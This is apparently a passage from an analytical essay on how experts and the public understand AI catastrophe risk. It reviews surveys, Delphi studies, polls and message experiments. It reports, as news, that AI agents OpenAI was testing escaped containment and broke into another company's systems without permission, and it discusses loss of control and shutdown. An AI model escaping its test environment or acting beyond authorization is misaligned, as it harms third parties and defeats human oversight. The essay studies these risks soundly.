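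According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, some of the warning's authors had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it. This made the warning unusually credible in one respect, because it is harder to suspect them of promoting their field, though a dramatic warning can also bring scientists attention.

The warning also seems defensible as a disclosure of hazardous information. Few people, if any, could act on it soon, while well-meaning scientists who hadn't heard it might have kept working towards the organism. According to a 2024 comment from the University of Hull, the technical barriers remained significant and left "ample time" to respond. Those barriers may fall, however, and the warning could then give an ambitious state the idea of making the organism.

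Other experts doubt the danger. According to slides on the website of the US National Academies, a mirror microbe would probably not infect people effectively and would struggle to compete with ordinary ones, and it is "unclear" whether even the most plausible case would be catastrophic. Both sides are predicting how an organism that doesn't exist would behave, and the most direct way to find out who is right would be to make one. The debate has continued at meetings in Manchester and at the National Academies, and in commentaries such as Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel (2025), *A New Social Compact to Grapple with “Mirror Life”*.

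Nautilus reports that some of the authors want the public, along with scientists and governments, to have time to help decide what happens next. There is little evidence so far of what the public thinks. GMWatch, which campaigns against genetic modification, passed the warning on to its readers in *“Mirror life” microbes pose “unprecedented risk” to life on Earth* (2025), but no opinion poll on mirror life seems to have appeared. The closest recent evidence is about synthetic cells, a different project. For *Public attitudes to potential synthetic cells applications*, Rook, Zwart and Dogterom (2025) surveyed 8,382 people in 13 European countries and described their attitudes as pragmatic support and ethical acceptance. But they asked about uses such as cancer treatment and recycling, so the results are weak evidence of how people would react to a warning of catastrophe.

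Researchers could still measure that reaction before mirror life becomes a practical possibility. They would have to explain mirror life to almost everyone they interviewed, and could give some people only the warning and others the warning with the sceptics' reply. Comparing the groups would show whether people who hear that experts disagree take the danger less seriously or just trust the experts less.

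## What an expert baseline for AI catastrophe could look like

Experts on AI catastrophe disagree even more widely than experts on mirror bacteria, although they can at least study existing AI systems. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the median of the 1,321 answers was 5 per cent and that the middle 90 per cent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 per cent.

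Someone planning interviews would need an expert baseline that shows how experts think a catastrophe could come about, and at which steps they disagree. A median estimate of 5 per cent can't serve as that baseline because it leaves out the causes. Two researchers who both say 5 per cent may be thinking of entirely different disasters.

### How the choice of experts changes the answer

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 experts. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Two-thirds of the experts were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were AI safety researchers or professionals. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

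| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The whole sample averaged 3.13 on the first statement, so it leaned slightly towards thinking the risks are overstated. A panel with equal numbers from the three groups would average 2.80 and lean slightly the other way. The organizer could therefore reverse the panel's verdict by changing only how many members come from each group.

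The gap between safety researchers and the other participants is large, but Field's figures for it are imprecise. Only about ten safety researchers took part, most of them from one fellowship programme in Cambridge, and only 10 per cent of the people Field emailed replied.

The least worried experts also knew the least about AI safety. Across the whole sample, 63 per cent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Field concludes that communicators should start by explaining such concepts. That may help, but the survey can't show that knowing less makes experts less worried. People who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, just as people who liked new technologies had more reason to read about nanotechnology.

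An expert baseline depends as much on the question asked as on who is on the panel. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey that asked over 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. Of the 3,718 answers the team analysed, 3.4 per cent mentioned existential risk and 4.0 per cent mentioned keeping AI under control, compared with 10.6 per cent for malicious use and 8.8 per cent for misinformation. Karanam sees this as a corrective to the media's focus on extinction.

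It is good evidence of what researchers are thinking about, but it doesn't conflict with the median of 5 per cent. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 in 20, and is certain that misinformation is already doing harm, might well name misinformation. "Malicious use" could also include an engineered pandemic, which would be a catastrophe by most definitions.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) got much higher figures in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In late 2025 they put 24 risks to 272 experts in a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then answer again. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organizations and governments carried on as they were. The highest figures were 21.5 per cent for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21.0 per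 cent for weapons and cyberattacks. The panel rated these two risks and competition between developers equally severe, at 3.49 out of 5, so the exact order of the top risks means little.

A catastrophe in this study meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could count. Noetel (2026), one of the Delphi researchers, reports in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* that expert forecasters put catastrophic AI risk at between 2 and 12 per cent by 2100. A longer period can't make a catastrophe less likely, so these lower figures must come from a different definition, different experts or both.

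### What the experts disagree about

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the steps at which experts' arguments diverge. They used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, then compared each optimistic argument about existential risk with each pessimistic one. They counted a dispute as a root if it would remain after the speakers settled the others. About 40 per cent of the roots concerned cause and effect, 26 per cent forecasts, 19 per cent current or past facts and 11 per cent values.

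One comparison is between Yann LeCun, an AI scientist who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligent system. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether many well-behaved AI systems could keep a bad one in check.

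Podcast guests are not a random sample of experts, and they may leave their values unspoken. Koçak and colleagues reply that their method also infers unspoken premises. They add that another project, in which opposing experts talked for months, also found that the experts disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. This is stronger evidence that the method extracts individual arguments accurately than that it later classifies the disputes between them correctly.

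"Cause and effect" is too broad a category for someone drawing a diagram, because it doesn't separate disputes about whether an arrow exists from disputes about its sign or strength. AI experts have every kind of dispute that arose over the earlier technologies.

| Kind of dispute | Example |
|---|---|
| Factor | Will AI systems have goals of their own? (In Field's survey, 37 per cent agreed that they would be tools without goals.) |
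| Direction | Will more capable AI make other AI systems easier or harder to control? |
| Size | How much will AI speed up AI research? |
| Value | How large a chance of catastrophe would be worth accepting for earlier medical cures? |
| Definition | Does a $100 billion loss count as a catastrophe? |

A range is usually enough when experts disagree about size, but not for their dispute over automating AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) considers what would happen if AI systems took over improving AI. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Better AI would do more research, which would produce still better AI, but each improvement might be harder to find than the last.

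Economists summarize the balance in a number called *r*, usually defined as how many times the software's efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles once. After one doubling of efficiency, the automated researchers do twice as much work a month, but the next doubling requires 2^(1/*r*) times as much work. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 times as long as the one before. This ratio is 0.89 if *r* is 1.2, so progress accelerates, and 1.19 if *r* is 0.8, so progress slows.

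Two experts who put *r* at 1.2 and 0.8 would expect opposite futures, even though they disagree only about its size. Chan and colleagues cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, and stress that these are substantially uncertain. The calculation also assumes that AI has automated all of the research and that nothing else, such as a shortage of computing power, holds it back. A communicator who gave only the range for *r* would leave out the most important fact, which is whether it is above or below 1.

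### What each earlier compromise would lose

Keeping only the arrows that every expert accepts would remove most of the argument about loss of control, because experts who see AI as a tool don't accept that it will pursue its own goals. Criminal misuse would probably stay in. The message would be accurate but would omit a danger that especially alarms safety researchers.

Merging all the experts' arrows into one chart would make it almost useless for spotting misconceptions. Koçak and colleagues list 70 mechanisms for existential risk alone, 38 on one side and 32 on the other, so nearly anything an interviewee said would match one of them. Labelling each arrow with the number and type of experts who drew it would help, as it would have for nanotechnology. But people often become safety researchers because they are worried, so their agreement partly reflects who chose that career, and academics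 who have never read the arguments aren't neutral judges either.

A diagram drawn from published papers would probably be biased towards danger, since a researcher who doubts some route to catastrophe has little reason to write a paper about it. It would also go out of date quickly. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. A search covering ten years, like the one for nanoparticles, would mostly collect claims about systems that nobody uses any more.

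If researchers had a language model draft the diagram, the baseline could show a consensus that doesn't exist among people. Kauk put the 2023 survey's question about extinction to 241 models, and the middle 90 per cent of their answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. The human answers varied five times as much. Loss of control made up 88 per cent of the models' answers about the most likely cause. Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect the models' training data, including published polls of experts.

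The Delphi study's 24 risks would make a ready-made expert diagram, but they have the same weakness as the nanotechnology software that researchers used as one. The risks are categories and don't show what causes the harm. "Dangerous capabilities", for example, covers harm from criminals, accidents, and AI systems that pursue goals nobody intended. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have pictured different causal pathways to the same level of harm.

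Separate maps for rival camps, which suited solar geoengineering, would keep the contradictions visible. Field's results suggest two maps, which Field calls "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". But many experts don't fit neatly into either. In the same survey, 43 per cent agreed that catastrophic risks were overstated and 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20 per cent agreed with both. Two maps would leave these people out, but averaging the maps or pooling the experts' probabilities would hide why they disagree.

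A purely technical diagram, like an engineer's diagram of a nuclear waste store, would leave out competition between developers, which the Delphi panel rated among the most severe risks. Adding the behavior of companies and governments would fill that gap, but AI researchers have no special expertise in predicting how they will behave. Comparing AI with its alternatives, as the Pittsburgh fact sheets did for carbon capture, would also require forecasts for a world that develops AI more slowly, which experts disagree about too.

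The lesson from synthetic biology is to date each arrow in the diagram and say whom it applies to. Of the lessons, this one would sacrifice the least, because its main drawback is that someone has to keep revising the dates.

Narrowing the question also seems worthwhile despite what it leaves out, as it did for nanoparticles in food. A diagram of one route to catastrophe can be exact enough to use, as long as the message includes the fact that there are other routes.

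### Six links in one route

Suppose a voter is deciding whether to support a law requiring AI companies to report how much of their research they have automated, one of the measures Chan and colleagues propose. The table below breaks one route from automated research to catastrophe into six links. The labels are provisional judgments based on the published disputes, and a real study would need to ask a panel of experts about each link.

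| Link | Status | Sentence for the message |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Companies hand more AI research to AI systems | Agreed | AI systems now write most of the code at some of the companies that build them. |
| 2. Automation speeds up AI progress | Disputed in size | Experts disagree about whether this will speed up progress a little or squeeze years of it into months. |
| 3. Companies and governments let the faster research continue | Matter of values | Slowing down could delay benefits such as new medicines, and how much delay to accept for more safety is for you to judge. |
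| 4. Faster research changes how well people can oversee AI | Disputed in direction | Some experts expect people to lose track of what AI systems are doing, while others expect AI to help people check. |
| 5. Poorly contained AI systems do things nobody authorized | Agreed that it can happen | In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems without permission. |
| 6. More capable systems do harm that people can't reverse | Disputed in size | Experts disagree widely about how likely such a failure is to become a permanent catastrophe. |

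Both links that experts agree on describe things that have already happened. Even this agreement is narrow, since experts can accept that AI does a growing share of AI research without agreeing on when, or whether, it will do all of it. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, puts the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent or more, while many researchers reject the idea of an intelligence explosion.

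The third link is a decision, so experts can predict what companies and governments will do but can't settle what they should do. Noetel reports that 80 per cent of 933 Australians surveyed would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI if it cut the chance of catastrophe from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. An expert who opposed that delay might have the same beliefs about AI as someone who supported it, but care more about the people earlier cures would save.

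Breaking the route into links also helps explain how experts' overall estimates can differ so much. In an invented example, expert A gives each of the four disputed links a 60 per cent chance, assuming that the earlier ones have happened, and expert B gives each a 20 per cent chance. (For the fourth link, this is the chance that oversight gets worse.) If the two agreed links are treated as certain, A's estimate for the whole route is 0.6⁴, or about 13 per cent, and B's is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent. Their estimates differ threefold on each link but 81-fold for the whole route. A message that reported only the two totals would make A and B seem to disagree much more about each link than they do. Neither total is an estimate of the risk from AI as a whole, since other routes would add to it.

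An interviewer could use the table to decide how to treat what people say. Someone who thinks that programmers at the leading AI companies still write all of the code by hand is mistaken. The claim "we could just switch it off" bears on the last two links, and in Field's survey 35 per cent of the experts agreed with it, although the safety researchers strongly disagreed. A radon researcher could have listed such a remark as a misconception and corrected it. Here it would be fairer to ask who would switch the AI off and how they would know when, and then to give both sides' reasons in the message.

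### Why ratings of scenarios are not a baseline

Researchers have already compared experts' views on AI with the public's, but mostly without asking about causes. *Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,110 members of the German public (1,100 according to the paper's tables) and 119 academic AI experts, mainly from Germany and the Netherlands. Each person rated 15 scenarios chosen at random from a list of 71 things AI might do or be within ten years. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100. The results included the following.

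| Within ten years, AI … | Likelihood: experts | Likelihood: public | Personal risk: experts | Personal risk: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76.0 | −19.8 | 30.7 | 42.3 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24.2 | 18.1 | 43.9 | 57.2 |
| knows everything about me | 34.6 | 43.8 | 74.4 | 60.8 |
| is misused by criminals | 90.5 | 67.7 | 77.8 | 68.4 |
| improves our health | 69.3 | 19.7 | −18.7 | 5.2 |

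Across all 71 scenarios, the experts on average saw more benefit and less risk than the public, and thought the scenarios more likely. But they were far more doubtful than the public that AI would destroy humanity or escape human control. Each person rated 15 scenarios, so only about 25 experts rated each one. The answers are also old for this subject. Petrova (2026), in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, notes that the team mainly sampled people in Germany in early 2023, soon after chatbots became front-page news.

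Petrova describes the study as mapping people's mental models, but the ratings don't show how people linked one scenario to another. On average, the public leaned towards thinking that humans would lose control of AI, but away from thinking that AI would destroy humanity. The ratings can't show whether people expected someone to regain control, expected the machines to be harmless, or had never connected the two scenarios. In a mental-models study, an interviewer would ask people what they thought would happen after humans lost control.

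Even a single risk rating is hard to interpret. The experts rated AI that destroys humanity as much less risky than AI that knows everything about them. They presumably didn't think extinction would be the milder outcome, so they must have considered how unlikely it seemed to them. Others may have rated how bad each scenario would be if it happened. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that they know little about why people rated individual scenarios as they did.

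None of these studies followed the full mental-models procedure for AI catastrophe. The closest is an interview study cited by Brauner and colleagues, in which Jensen and colleagues (2024) asked 25 members of the American public and 20 AI experts about AI in general. Both groups talked about bias, secrecy, the pursuit of profit and the need for human oversight, which are possible causes of a catastrophe, but the summary of the interviews doesn't connect them to one.

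## How everyday use of AI changes what interviews find

Most people interviewed about AI will have used it, often on the day of the interview. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. By contrast, nobody in Keith's interviews had ever used carbon capture, and nobody has yet lived under a layer of stratospheric particles.

National figures for AI use vary widely with the sample and the question. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 adults online in December 2025 and found that 92.7 per cent had used a chatbot and about 68 per cent used one every week. But the respondents came from a website that pays people to answer surveys, and 89 per cent rated their digital skills as good or very good. A 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC, which Enock and Margetts cite, found that 58 per cent of people in the UK had used a chatbot and 35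 per cent did so weekly. Yet *Tailored to you* (2026) cites surveys in which over half of British adults and about a quarter of American adults reported using AI every day. Daily users can't outnumber weekly users, so either the samples differed or people were counting things other than chatbots as AI, such as the summaries above search results.

In Enock and Margetts's survey, 77 per cent of respondents were enthusiastic about the possible benefits of chatbots and 70 per cent were worried about the risks, so at least 47 per cent were both. Americans seem gloomier. In an October poll, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In another poll, 73 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*).

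### Interviewing people who already use the technology

Researchers studying AI can skip the briefing that Keith's participants read aloud. They can open with "tell me about AI", as in a standard interview, and expect people to talk for several minutes. People's statements about chatbots are also less likely to be pseudo-opinions, because they are based on experience of using them.

Recruitment becomes harder because non-users are easy to miss. If 93 per cent of an online panel has used AI, 30 interviews drawn from it will include about two people who haven't. A sample of 30 matching the Ipsos figure would include about 13. The researcher has to look for non-users deliberately because they may hold quite different beliefs.

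The expert diagram should also label whether each factor works the same way in today's consumer products as in the more capable systems that worry safety researchers. Otherwise, the interviewer could mistake a remark that is true of a chatbot for an error about AI, or the reverse.

The later steps change less. In the survey, researchers can ask about chatbots directly but still have to explain less familiar systems. The message can refer to things readers have seen for themselves. Researchers who test the message over several weeks need a control group, because readers will keep using AI in the meantime, which may change their minds.

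### What users notice and what they leave out

The best evidence on what people say about AI without a briefing comes from Carnegie Mellon, where the mental-models method began. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 Americans online in August 2025. They compared people's answers with an expert account, a published list of the ways generative AI fails. It was not a mental-models study, because they did not draw a causal diagram.

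The team wrote 24 short scenarios about an invented chatbot called Waso, two for each of 12 kinds of failure, and eight specialists in responsible AI checked them. In one scenario, someone organizing a trivia night asks Waso for African countries beginning with K, and Waso replies that there are none. Each participant saw one scenario. Half read only the first part and said what they thought could go wrong, while the others also read about the failure. Everyone then described a possible consequence.

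Of the answers from people who had to think of a failure themselves, 27.8 per cent mentioned poor or unsatisfactory output, and 26.7 per cent mentioned hallucination, when a system states something false as fact. People rarely mentioned malicious use or how companies collect data, although both are common in published reports of AI incidents. Li and colleagues conclude that users notice the failures they experience directly and overlook those that begin earlier, in how companies design and release the systems.

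That is probably right, but the scenarios exaggerate it. A person picturing a trivia night has little reason to think of criminals, and the researchers acknowledge that asking participants to imagine themselves as the user may have discouraged them from mentioning misuse. None of the 24 scenarios involved an AI system acting on its own, and the researchers coded "issues of alignment" (whether a system pursues the goals people intended) under a leftover category, "generic AI failure". The study therefore can't show how many participants would have thought of losing control of AI if prompted.

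Before the scenarios, participants explained their opinion of AI's overall impact. Job losses were mentioned by 12.8 per cent, the environment by 11.6 per cent and a loss of creativity or critical thinking by 10.4 per cent, while 42.9 per cent wrote only positive comments. Li and colleagues suggest that the environmental answers may reflect growing awareness, since earlier studies had not found much concern about the environment. But the question asked about AI's impact "on you, people around you, society, and the environment", so its wording may have prompted some of those answers.

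The sample also limits the findings. Ninety-three per cent had used generative AI and 85 per cent had used ChatGPT, when the Pew Research Center put national ChatGPT use at 34 per cent. The 63 non-users raised data collection more often than users did, and one non-user described the technology as built on theft. A sample with more non-users would probably have produced a longer list of problems.

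### From a chatbot's mistakes to systems that act alone

People who know AI as a chatbot will tend to use the chatbot as their analogy for everything else called AI. The systems that worry safety researchers include agents, which carry out many steps on their own after a single instruction. The table gives illustrative examples of inferences a user might draw.

| Experience with a chatbot | Inference about a more capable agent | Does it hold? |
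|---|---|---|
| It states false things confidently | Somebody should check its reports of its own work | Yes |
| It fails at easy questions | It will be too incompetent to do much harm | Not necessarily, since a system can fail at easy tasks and succeed at hard ones |
| It waits for me to type | It will do only what somebody asks | No, it can take steps that nobody asked for |
| I can close the window | Somebody can always stop it | Experts disagree |

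People can also draw opposite conclusions from the same experience. One person who sees Waso forget Kenya might decide that AI is too stupid to be dangerous, while another might decide that putting it in charge of a power station would be dangerous. As with comparisons to nuclear waste, the interviewer has to ask what the person concludes from it.

One of Li and colleagues' participants did use a fault learned in a harmless setting to reason about a dangerous one. This person had asked AI for recipes before but would not do so in a scenario about cooking for a friend with a nut allergy, because AI makes mistakes and the result could be fatal.

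There is some evidence that people can learn to check a chatbot's answers, such as its dates and quotations, without changing their view of AI in general. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), people saw warnings while they used a chatbot. The warnings made them more doubtful about individual answers, but their overall trust in chatbots fell by only 0.07 points, which could be due to chance.

People get ideas about AI from films as well as from chatbots. Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at Pew, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in 2025 that a notable share of people answering in their own words mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*. She could not recall a film that portrayed smartphones as sinister. An interviewee may therefore have one idea of AI from work and another from films, and may never have tried to connect them.

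### Whether use makes people less worried

Surveys that compare users with non-users suggest that using AI reassures people. Li and colleagues found that most non-users in their sample had negative opinions of AI's capabilities and impact, while users were overwhelmingly positive about both, and those who considered themselves proficient were the most positive. They cite an earlier study in which frequent users also trusted AI more and saw less risk in it. In another study they cite, people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks, while those who had used it tended to recognize its benefits. Knowing about AI may therefore affect people's opinions of it differently than using it does.

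None of these comparisons shows that using AI changes people's views of it, because people choose whether to use it. Suppose that 40 people in 100 are worried about AI, and that 10 of those 40 use it, as do 45 of the other 60. A survey would then find that 18 per cent of users are worried (10 out of 55), compared with 67 per cent of non-users (30 out of 45), even if using AI had never changed anybody's mind.

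Comparisons over time can mislead in a similar way. Suppose employers then require 20 more of the worried people to use AI. Now 30 of the 75 users and 10 of the 25 non-users are worried, which is 40 per cent of each group. Worry among users has risen from 18 to 40 per cent and the gap between the groups has disappeared, although nobody has changed their mind. Self-selection also complicated the nanotechnology surveys, but few employers required people to learn about nanotechnology.

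Trends among young adults are some evidence against the idea that people grow steadily calmer about AI as they become familiar with it. TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* reports Pew figures showing that the share of Americans under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31 per cent in 2021 to 55 per cent in 2026. Chatbots became widely available during those years, and in Britain younger adults are more likely than older ones to use them. But the rise may reflect worries about finding work, which young people could have whether or not they use AI.

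Studies that follow the same people avoid part of the problem, because each person serves as their own comparison. Their results don't point in a single direction:

- In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), researchers followed 114 people for over a year. The participants reported growing dependence on AI, while their positive and negative attitudes both weakened.
- In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), which surveyed users three times, people came to see AI as more reliable but rated the safety of their data lower.
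- In *Tailored to you*, people who had repeated sessions with a chatbot found it increasingly competent and useful, and felt closer to it, whichever version they had.

If attitudes weaken in both directions, someone may become less worried about AI without becoming more enthusiastic. Someone else may come to trust its answers more and its handling of data less, and it wouldn't be useful to describe that person as more or less worried overall. A single question about concern would miss both changes.

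To separate the effect of using AI from that of everything else that happened in the same months, such as news reports and better products, researchers have to assign people to different kinds of use, not just follow them over time. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) did this for five weeks, asking some participants to use AI for social and emotional purposes for at least ten minutes a day and others to use it as usual. But the researchers were studying attachment to AI, not concern about its risks.

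In a similar experiment, researchers could assign some people to use an ordinary chatbot and others to use an agent that carries out long tasks, then ask both groups a few months later what they thought could go wrong. This would show whether different kinds of experience with AI lead to different beliefs, without requiring a group with no experience of AI, which would be hard to find.

People may also get used to a risk without worrying less about it. In *Risk Denial in the Age of AI*, Meier, Fragnière and Dubosson (2026) expected their 13 interviewees to deny the risks of AI. Instead, the interviewees mentioned threats to jobs and privacy but felt unable to do anything about them. This is weak evidence, because the researchers chose the participants for convenience and showed them an alarming scenario first. But it suggests that interviewers should ask people whether they see a danger and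 also what they think anyone could do about it.

### What people made of the agents that broke out

Anyone who followed the news in the summer of 2026 could draw ideas about AI from the break-in by OpenAI's agents, which had escaped a controlled test, as well as from using AI themselves. The break-in was closer to catastrophe than anything people see in a chat window. Keith's interviewees had to take their examples of disasters from other industries.

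Poll results changed less than one might expect. In the Quinnipiac poll published on 30 September, 53 per cent of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39 per cent of the 1,277 adults in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September thought AI was having a negative impact on society. That was the highest share since the question was first asked in March, but only three points higher than in August. If the August sample was about as large, a difference of up to about four points could be chance. The August poll is also a poor baseline because it came after the first reports of the break-in.

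The polls are harder to interpret because other events could also have raised concern. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned over the danger of extinction, and 69 per cent of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

General questions may also miss changes in people's mental models. Someone who expected AI to do more harm than good in March because of job losses, and in September because of escaping agents, would give the same answer both times. The Quinnipiac pollsters did ask which danger worried people more, and 52 per cent chose people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 per cent chose autonomous agents doing so. No earlier figures for this question seem to be available, so it is unclear whether the incidents raised the second figure.

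Interviews could show what people think happened in the break-in. One person might take the word "escaped" to mean that an AI copied itself onto the internet and is still at large, or that it wanted to be free. Another might assume that an employee told the agents to attack. These beliefs lead to different ideas about how to prevent another break-in, so an interviewer should ask people to tell the story step by step before correcting any of it.

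### How far the older cases still apply

One could argue that studies of earlier technologies are of little use to anyone studying AI. The main difficulty in those studies was that people had no beliefs to report, and people who use AI every week have plenty. On this view, researchers should go back to the radon studies, where people also reasoned from things they knew firsthand.

The opposing argument is that using chatbots doesn't make people familiar with the dangers of AI. Nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe, and knowing how a chatbot behaves may be no more help in judging the risk of one than knowing how fizzy water behaves is in judging the risk of a carbon dioxide store. Familiarity could even make matters worse, because daily users of chatbots may feel well informed about AI in general, whereas people who have never heard of a technology usually know that they haven't.

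The second argument seems stronger for catastrophe, but it goes too far if it assumes that people start with no ideas. They can draw on films, news reports and their own experience, which is more than most people had for carbon storage. An interview could therefore begin in the ordinary way and become more like Keith's only when it reaches systems the interviewee has never encountered. The interviewer would note whether each belief came from the news, a film, the briefing or the interviewee's own use of AI.

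To test how much familiarity helps, researchers could also interview daily users and people who have hardly used AI, and count how many of the six links from automated research to catastrophe each person mentions before any briefing. A difference between the groups would be hard to explain, because people choose for themselves whether to use AI. But if daily users mentioned no more links than the others, there would be little reason to think that using a chatbot teaches people how a catastrophe could happen.

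## Tests of AI risk messages against the earlier cases

Researchers have tested messages about AI catastrophe on well over 10,000 people since the start of 2024, so it is possible to check whether findings from the earlier technologies also apply to AI. None of them set out to do this or followed the full mental-models procedure, so comparing their results with the older ones takes some interpretation.

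### Whether catastrophe crowds out present harms

Some critics of extinction warnings argue that they distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. This resembles the moral hazard worry about solar geoengineering, that learning about it would weaken support for cutting emissions. Most experiments found no such effect. If AI is similar, warnings of catastrophe should leave concern about present harms roughly unchanged.

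*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

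The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They had no consistent effect on concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference was not quite statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, readers of the headlines rated it 0.11 points higher. A rough calculation from the published *p*-value gives a range for that effect from a fall of 0.2 to a rise of 0.4, which is good evidence against a fall as large as the one in the second experiment.

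The AI evidence therefore supports the prediction, at least for the worries people report. But rating scales don't limit total concern, so a participant can give nine out of ten to both extinction and bias. Front-page space and parliamentary time are limited, so one danger could still displace another there. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

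### How easily new opinions move

Dutch researchers found that people's first opinions of carbon capture were highly unstable. If first opinions about AI catastrophe are also unstable, people new to the subject should change their minds more than well-informed people after hearing an argument, and their new opinions may not last.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that systems trained on human writing may be better at understanding human goals. Before and after the event, attendees chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction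 or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Of about 180 attendees, 89 could be matched across both surveys.

| Heard or read about the subject before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
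| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The average answer rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 61 per cent of people chose the same range both times. The median makes the change look larger, because it moved from the 40–60 per cent range to the 60–80 per cent range.

Newcomers did move the most. They started with estimates similar to everyone else's, so this wasn't because they had more room to rise. They also gained the most confidence, 0.8 points on a five-point scale, after about an hour. The carbon capture studies give some reason to be wary of confidence gained that quickly.

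The audience was far from typical, because people had chosen to attend a talk about a book with that title. Before it began, 93 per cent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 per cent of American voters in a 2023 poll. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this, and that people may have felt pressure to report more worry after hearing the case for it. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the paper. The survey asked about prior knowledge only after the talk, when people who had just learned a lot may have underestimated what they knew before. The fall among experts comes from two people's answers.

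The Harvard survey weakly supports the prediction that newcomers change their opinions most. Nobody reported asking them again weeks later, so there is no evidence on whether their new opinions last.

They might also have moved the other way after a different event. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls in which a total of about 570 people estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe before and after reading one of 11 texts. In the first poll, people were much more likely to lower their estimates than to raise them, although most of the texts argued that AI was dangerous. A reader commented on the AI Impacts blog that adding counterarguments had reversed the direction of the effect. The organization calls its work "small and scrappy", so this is only weak evidence, but information about carbon capture also moved people's opinions in both directions,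 depending on what it included.

### The wording and the content

Natural analogies barely changed support for geoengineering, while an exaggerated promise about what it could do had a clearer effect. This suggests that the wording of a message about AI will matter less than what the message claims.

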